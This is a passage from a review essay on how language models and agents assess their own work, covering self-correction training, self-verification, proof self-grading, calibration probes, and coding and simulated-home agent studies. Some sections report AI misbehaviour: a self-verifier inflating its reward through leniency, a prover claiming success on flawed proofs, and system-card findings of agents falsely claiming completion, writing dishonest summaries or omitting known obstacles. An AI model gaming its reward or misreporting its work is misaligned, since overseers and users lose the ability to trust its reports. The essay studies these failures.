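| Maths (MATH), before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths (MATH), after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval), before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval), after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

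In maths, SCoRe raised accuracy on the second answer by 23 points. Better first answers accounted for 7.4 of these, changing fewer right answers to wrong ones for 14.4, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2. So SCoRe mostly taught the model not to spoil right answers, which a model could also manage by never changing its answers. The programming results are better evidence of self-correction, because the share of problems the model corrected nearly doubled even though its first answers were slightly worse.

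Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting alone using equal computation, a comparison that many prompting studies had left out. Sampling 32 solutions to each maths problem and voting on the answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

### Training only the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues separated solving from checking more cleanly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). They trained one copy of each model to solve maths problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The second copy received no reward for solving problems. Its training batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting every solution would have been right only half the time.

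The table shows average accuracy in solving problems from six benchmarks, and accuracy in judging solutions that a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written.

| | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
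| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Practice at judging their own work made the models better at judging another model's work, so at least part of what they learned was a general skill in checking maths. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking holds for the two smaller models here. But practice at solving improved the 7B model's judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from practice at judging.

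More surprisingly, models trained only to judge answers could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with less text. The 7B model used 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. For the smallest model, however, training to solve had brought little improvement to match. On MATH-500, a vote among its answers was right 52.2% of the time without training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Alternating between the two kinds of training beat training on solving alone at all three model sizes, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

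Training the 1.5B model to judge answers turned its verdicts from a harmful addition to majority voting into a slightly useful one. Before training, combining the verdicts with a majority vote across samples changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four benchmarks. After training, the change was between 0 and +3.4 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so it amounts to one more problem solved.

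### Grading one's own proofs

Checking a proof's conclusion against an answer key isn't enough, because a proof may reach a true conclusion through a false step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score whole proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. It could still receive full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to assess whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the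 same.

The model that wrote the proofs had a familiar weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. So Shao and colleagues made honest self-grading part of its reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of self-analysis

The verifier scores the proof. If the proof scores 0 and the model rates it 1, the model gets no reward. If the model reports the failure and explains it well, the reward is 0.24. The reward is much higher, at 1, for a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment.

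This reward favours correct verdicts over calibrated ones. If a model thinks its proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, the accuracy part of the self-grade is worth 0.6 on average for claiming a score of 1, 0.5 for claiming 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming 0. The model does best by claiming the proof is perfect, despite the 40% chance that it is worthless.

The model then used its own grades to search for better proofs. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it revised its proofs until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. The average proof improved with more rounds. Among 32 parallel attempts, the proofs that the model rated highest were clearly better than average. But the final verifier graded these proofs, so the results would not show whether the model had learned to write proofs with flaws that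 this verifier misses.

Human experts marked the competition results. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of search to get these scores. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Its own checks steered the search, so self-assessment presumably helped, but Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a model trained without the self-grading term.

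They do report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is direct evidence that the model can usefully assess its own reasoning on very hard problems, but it comes from only 24 competition problems, four of which the model did not fully solve.

The verifier was first trained on human scores, and a program of repeated checks took over the labelling in the last two rounds. Relying on a model's own verdicts without such safeguards is risky. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found that a model acting as the verifier for its own training could inflate its reward by becoming too lenient, and they had to add an explicit stabilising step to prevent this.

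### Confidence far from the training topics

Training can evidently improve self-assessment. Yax and colleagues looked most closely at what models learn from it. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They then tested the models on topics left out of that training. For example, models trained on most medical subjects had to predict their accuracy in ophthalmology.

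The percentages that the models stated before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, while the predictions made after training had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison overstates the effect of training, because the method of measurement also changed. The later predictions came from a probe at the end of the network, trained together with small adjustments to the network's weights. Those adjustments left the network unable to answer the questions, so the result was a specialised predictor built from a copy of the model, rather than a chatbot that states its confidence more accurately.

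Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

A model that reliably chooses the same wrong answer has high consistency but low accuracy. Suppose it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 1% and its consistency is 88%. If the 97% had gone to the right option, its accuracy would be 97%, but its consistency would still be 88%. A predictor that follows consistency would give both cases the same high confidence.

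On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Many questions that the model almost never answered correctly received high confidence. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Arithmetic differed because its test questions were close to the training questions. The held-out topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models science or medical questions, the models' predictions again tracked consistency. Across all the question sets, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely predictions matched consistency and the less closely they matched accuracy.

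The order of learning fits this account. Predictions followed consistency early in training and matched accuracy only later. On science and medicine, they matched accuracy only for the questions used in training. Yax and colleagues compare this later stage to an outside observer learning from a model's record which subjects it is good at. Consistency, by contrast, is a property of the model's current state and exists for any question. A probe halfway through the network also followed consistency, so the signal didn't simply come from the final output.

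Consistency is a useful signal, but on a multiple-choice question one can calculate it from the option probabilities in a single pass, without training. The trained predictor therefore mostly reproduced a signal that was already available when it was tested on topics far from those it was trained on.

Yax and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect errors they make consistently, because a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. That may be too pessimistic. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) still did somewhat better than chance on errors that models repeated in every sample. The models in the experiment by Yax and colleagues also predicted their success before answering and wrote no working, so they had no steps to check. The experiment shows how poorly models forecast gaps in their knowledge, but not whether training could help them catch a faulty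 multiplication such as 17 × 24 = 398 after writing it down.

The other training studies don't settle that question for confident errors on unfamiliar subjects. Damani and colleagues tested new subjects, but their AUROC of 0.68 combines errors the model repeats with errors it makes only occasionally. The model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers there often added up to more than 100%. Chen and colleagues tested only maths, and they discarded training problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, which removes many of the mistakes a model makes reliably. DeepSeekMath-V2 was tested on the kind of proof problems it had trained on. A direct test would use an unfamiliar subject, keep only questions on which the trained model gives the same answer every time, and measure whether its confidence is lower when that answer is wrong.

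## Self-assessment by agents and in practical work

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next, often for dozens of steps, and its success depends on the whole sequence. If a job takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the agent estimated its accuracy at 99.4% per step, it would predict a 74% chance of success. Overestimating its accuracy on each step by 1.4 percentage points would roughly double its estimate for the whole job.

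In practice an agent can often recover from a mistake, because tools return evidence that the model didn't generate. A failing test can expose a bug that the model would never notice by rereading its code. If tests let the agent find and repair half of its mistakes, it effectively gets 99% of steps right and succeeds about 60% of the time. The value of an agent's self-assessment therefore depends heavily on what the agent can observe at the time.

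### Coding agents that can't run the tests

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each run lasted up to about 15 minutes. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It saw the task description and existing code beforehand, the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the patch (the proposed changes) and altered code afterwards. These assessors could read and search files, but they could not run the code or its tests.

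| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

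The estimates were far too high both before and after the work. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks put it below 30%. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models (lower is better). All the actual scores were worse, ranging from 0.26 for Claude after a search for bugs to 0.77 for Gemini's forecasts.

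Forecasts ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews did for all three models, even though the forecasters had less information. The evidence for this difference is weak because the confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. With so few successes, the study can't clearly establish that either kind of estimate is better than guessing.

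Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know an exact setting name in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. They also state that reviewers were less well calibrated than forecasters, but their figures support this only for GPT, whose calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Gemini's fell from 0.77 to 0.66, and Claude's hardly changed.

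Estimates made during a run would be useful if they could identify early the runs that will fail. Average confidence fell as the runs went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude, but it fell on successful runs too. Claude's fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 on runs that failed, so stopping the runs with the steepest drops would have been slightly worse than stopping runs at random. Gemini's estimates became more informative, with an AUROC of 0.49 a quarter of the way through and 0.64 from the halfway point on, but with only 22 successes this is weak evidence.

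Models' preference for their own work doesn't explain their overconfidence. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Kaddour and colleagues count this gap as self-preference, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT had solved more of the tasks, so its patches may have looked better to both.

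### Asking for bugs

The researchers also tried telling the reviewer to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a probability, rather than just asking it whether the patch was correct. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the reviewer with the ordinary prompt saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer correctly found that a later function would still leave the new field out of the results, and gave the patch 25%.

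This prompt produced the lowest calibration error for every model, at about twice the cost ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). It might have lowered confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, which would help identify the bad ones. Or it might have lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which improves calibration whenever a model is overconfident but doesn't help identify the bad patches.

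The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's confidence almost equally on failed and solved tasks, by 12 and 11 points, and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Kaddour and colleagues then recalibrated GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. This cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The low error doesn't show that the reviews could separate good patches from bad ones, because a reviewer that gave every patch a 35% chance of success would have an error of zero. Still, the result showed that GPT's extra searching gave no benefit that a simple correction couldn't provide. The correction requires tasks with known outcomes, so the prompt may still be useful to someone who has none.

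The results for the other two models are more promising. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both suggest better detection of bad patches.

Consulting several models wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and those unanimous predictions were right only 13% of the time. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right more often, but still in just 38% of those cases.

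### Agents that can see what happened

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested self-assessment in a simulated home. Eight models controlled a figure that had to wave, find objects, eat bread, clean up a stain or combine several such jobs. In each round, the model received an image from the figure's viewpoint, a text record of the figure's state and the objects in view, and the history of the run. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the figure drop a mop or stop short of its destination. It sent no error message, so the model had to notice the change itself.

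Before starting, the model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet. During the run, it reported which ones it had met so far, whether its latest action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and what final result it now expected. After the run, it reported which requirements it had met. The model gave a confidence figure with each report, and a list of requirements counted as correct only if it matched the simulator's record exactly.

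All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the run than before it. Their calibration improved too.

| | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.872 | 0.806 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.736 | 0.865 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.772 | 0.817 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.261 | 0.092 | 0.758 | 0.835 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.336 | 0.130 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
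| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.492 | 0.331 | 0.715 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.552 | 0.354 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.401 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.738 |

This seems to contradict the coding study, where seeing the finished work brought no reliable benefit. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers could observe different things. Whether a patch works depends on what happens when the code runs, and the coding reviewers couldn't run it, so they still had to predict the result. In the simulator, the events had already happened. If the task was to put a key on a table, the last image and the list of visible objects might show the key there, so the model mostly had to look for it.

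The simulator study also used models that were almost a year newer, and it defined AUROC differently. In the simulator study, a model that failed a task and correctly reported the failure had made a correct judgement, whereas AUROC in the coding study measured only whether solved tasks got higher estimates than failed ones. The benefit of hindsight was also modest by AUROC, which rose for five of the eight models and fell for three.

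The high AUROCs before the run are probably due in large part to the mix of tasks, since waving is easier than a chain of chores. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong reports within the same run, which holds the task fixed. For reports on current progress, the average AUROC within a run was between 0.70 and 0.95 for seven models and 0.56 for Gemini. These results are much better than most comparisons of solutions to a single problem, which suggests that confidence responded to what was happening in the run. Timing may explain some of this, because progress reports became less accurate late in a run, when most models also lowered their confidence. For judgements about a single action, the range was 0.50 to 0.82, and Gemini was again no better than chance.

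The models remained overconfident throughout. Late in the runs, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. They identified real progress fairly well, but often reported progress where there was none and failed to report setbacks. In one task, the simulated figure had to wash its face and eat bread. The model made it pick up and eat an eggplant, then reported progress with 96% confidence. In another case, DeepSeek made the figure pick up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. When the simulator then made the figure drop the mop, DeepSeek reported no change with the same confidence.

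Such mistakes also made the forecasts worse. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast in the same round, its estimate of how much it would eventually complete rose by an average of 31 points, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. Other revisions were more useful. Models changed their forecasts in only one of every eight rounds, but when they did, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points on average.

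Yang and colleagues cut the calibration error for every model and every type of report by rescaling confidence, and they tested the correction on tasks not used to fit it. The error in DeepSeek's confidence before the run, for example, fell from 0.552 to 0.134. The lowest error in the study, 0.0003, was for Gemini's judgements about single actions, where the rescaled scores were so similar that they all fell into one bin. The error was low because those scores matched Gemini's average accuracy, but they contained almost no information about which judgements were right.

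### What developers report

Companies that build agents test whether their own agents accurately report what they did, and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself.

In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card for the earlier Fable 5, reports that in a related test Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those rates carry over to ordinary use, users can rely on a summary far more than they could a few months earlier, but a test on chosen scenarios can't establish that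 the rates do carry over.

OpenAI's latest models moved in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's own summary, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The two companies' results aren't comparable, since each used its own tests and compared new models with its own older ones.

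Measurements of this kind mix errors in self-assessment with misleading reporting. An agent that believes a failed test passed has misjudged its work, while one that knows the test failed and leaves it out of its report has assessed its work correctly but described it misleadingly. OpenAI's summary describes the omitted obstacles as "known", so they are evidence about honesty more than about self-assessment. Both failures mislead the user, but they need different remedies, because better judgement wouldn't help an agent that already has the right answer and doesn't report it.

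The card for Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, contains a clearer case of misjudgement. Expert teams used the model for demanding biology tasks, and according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it tended to overestimate how novel a small variation on existing work was. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and also poorly calibrated about which technical details mattered. This is a qualitative finding from one exercise, but no test suite measures novelty, so the model had little besides its own judgement to rely on. Much professional work is similar, because no program can determine whether a report is good.

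### Where the assurance for a proof comes from

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because software can completely check a proof written in a formal language. This software, called a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they were.

The model may well have checked its argument many times, and those checks may have been essential to finding the proof. But the researchers' reading and the formal check gave other mathematicians reason to accept the proof, regardless of how confident the model said it was. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

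The experiment with 87 open conjectures, described earlier, shows how important this outside check is. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced computer-checked proofs for nine of the conjectures, but its forecasts implied about six times as many solutions.

Few proofs used to be formally checked because the work took so much human labour. Models now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. As formalisation becomes easier, mathematicians have less need to ask how sure the model is.

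### The model's judgement and the help of its tools

Success in practice is hard to interpret for the same reason. When an agent correctly reports that a job is done, it may have relied on its own judgement, the tests it ran, or both. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 35 are correct. All 35 correct ones pass the available tests, as do 20 of the 65 faulty ones. If the agent reports success whenever the tests pass, 35 of its 55 reports (64%) are right, and a one-line script following the same rule would do equally well.

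Now suppose the agent also reads the patches that passed, and withdraws eight of the faulty ones and two of the correct ones. Then 33 of its 45 remaining reports are right, or 73%. The agent's own judgement has added nine points to the gain from the tests. A user who sees only the 73% can't separate the two gains, and might credit the model with the whole improvement over 35%.

Separating judgement from observation requires having the same model review the same work with and without the test results, and comparing both reviews with a simple rule that uses only the test results. Neither agent study was designed to make that comparison. Kaddour and colleagues withheld the tests, so their results apply to reviewers who can only read the work. Because Yang and colleagues gave every model the images and object records, their results reflect judgement and observation together.

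Even that experiment would leave some ambiguity, because agents often choose their own checks. In the pencil problem, a calculator can show that 17 × 24 is 408, not 398, but the model has to decide to use it, and the calculator can't confirm that the problem called for multiplication. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a task can write code and tests that share the same misunderstanding, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.
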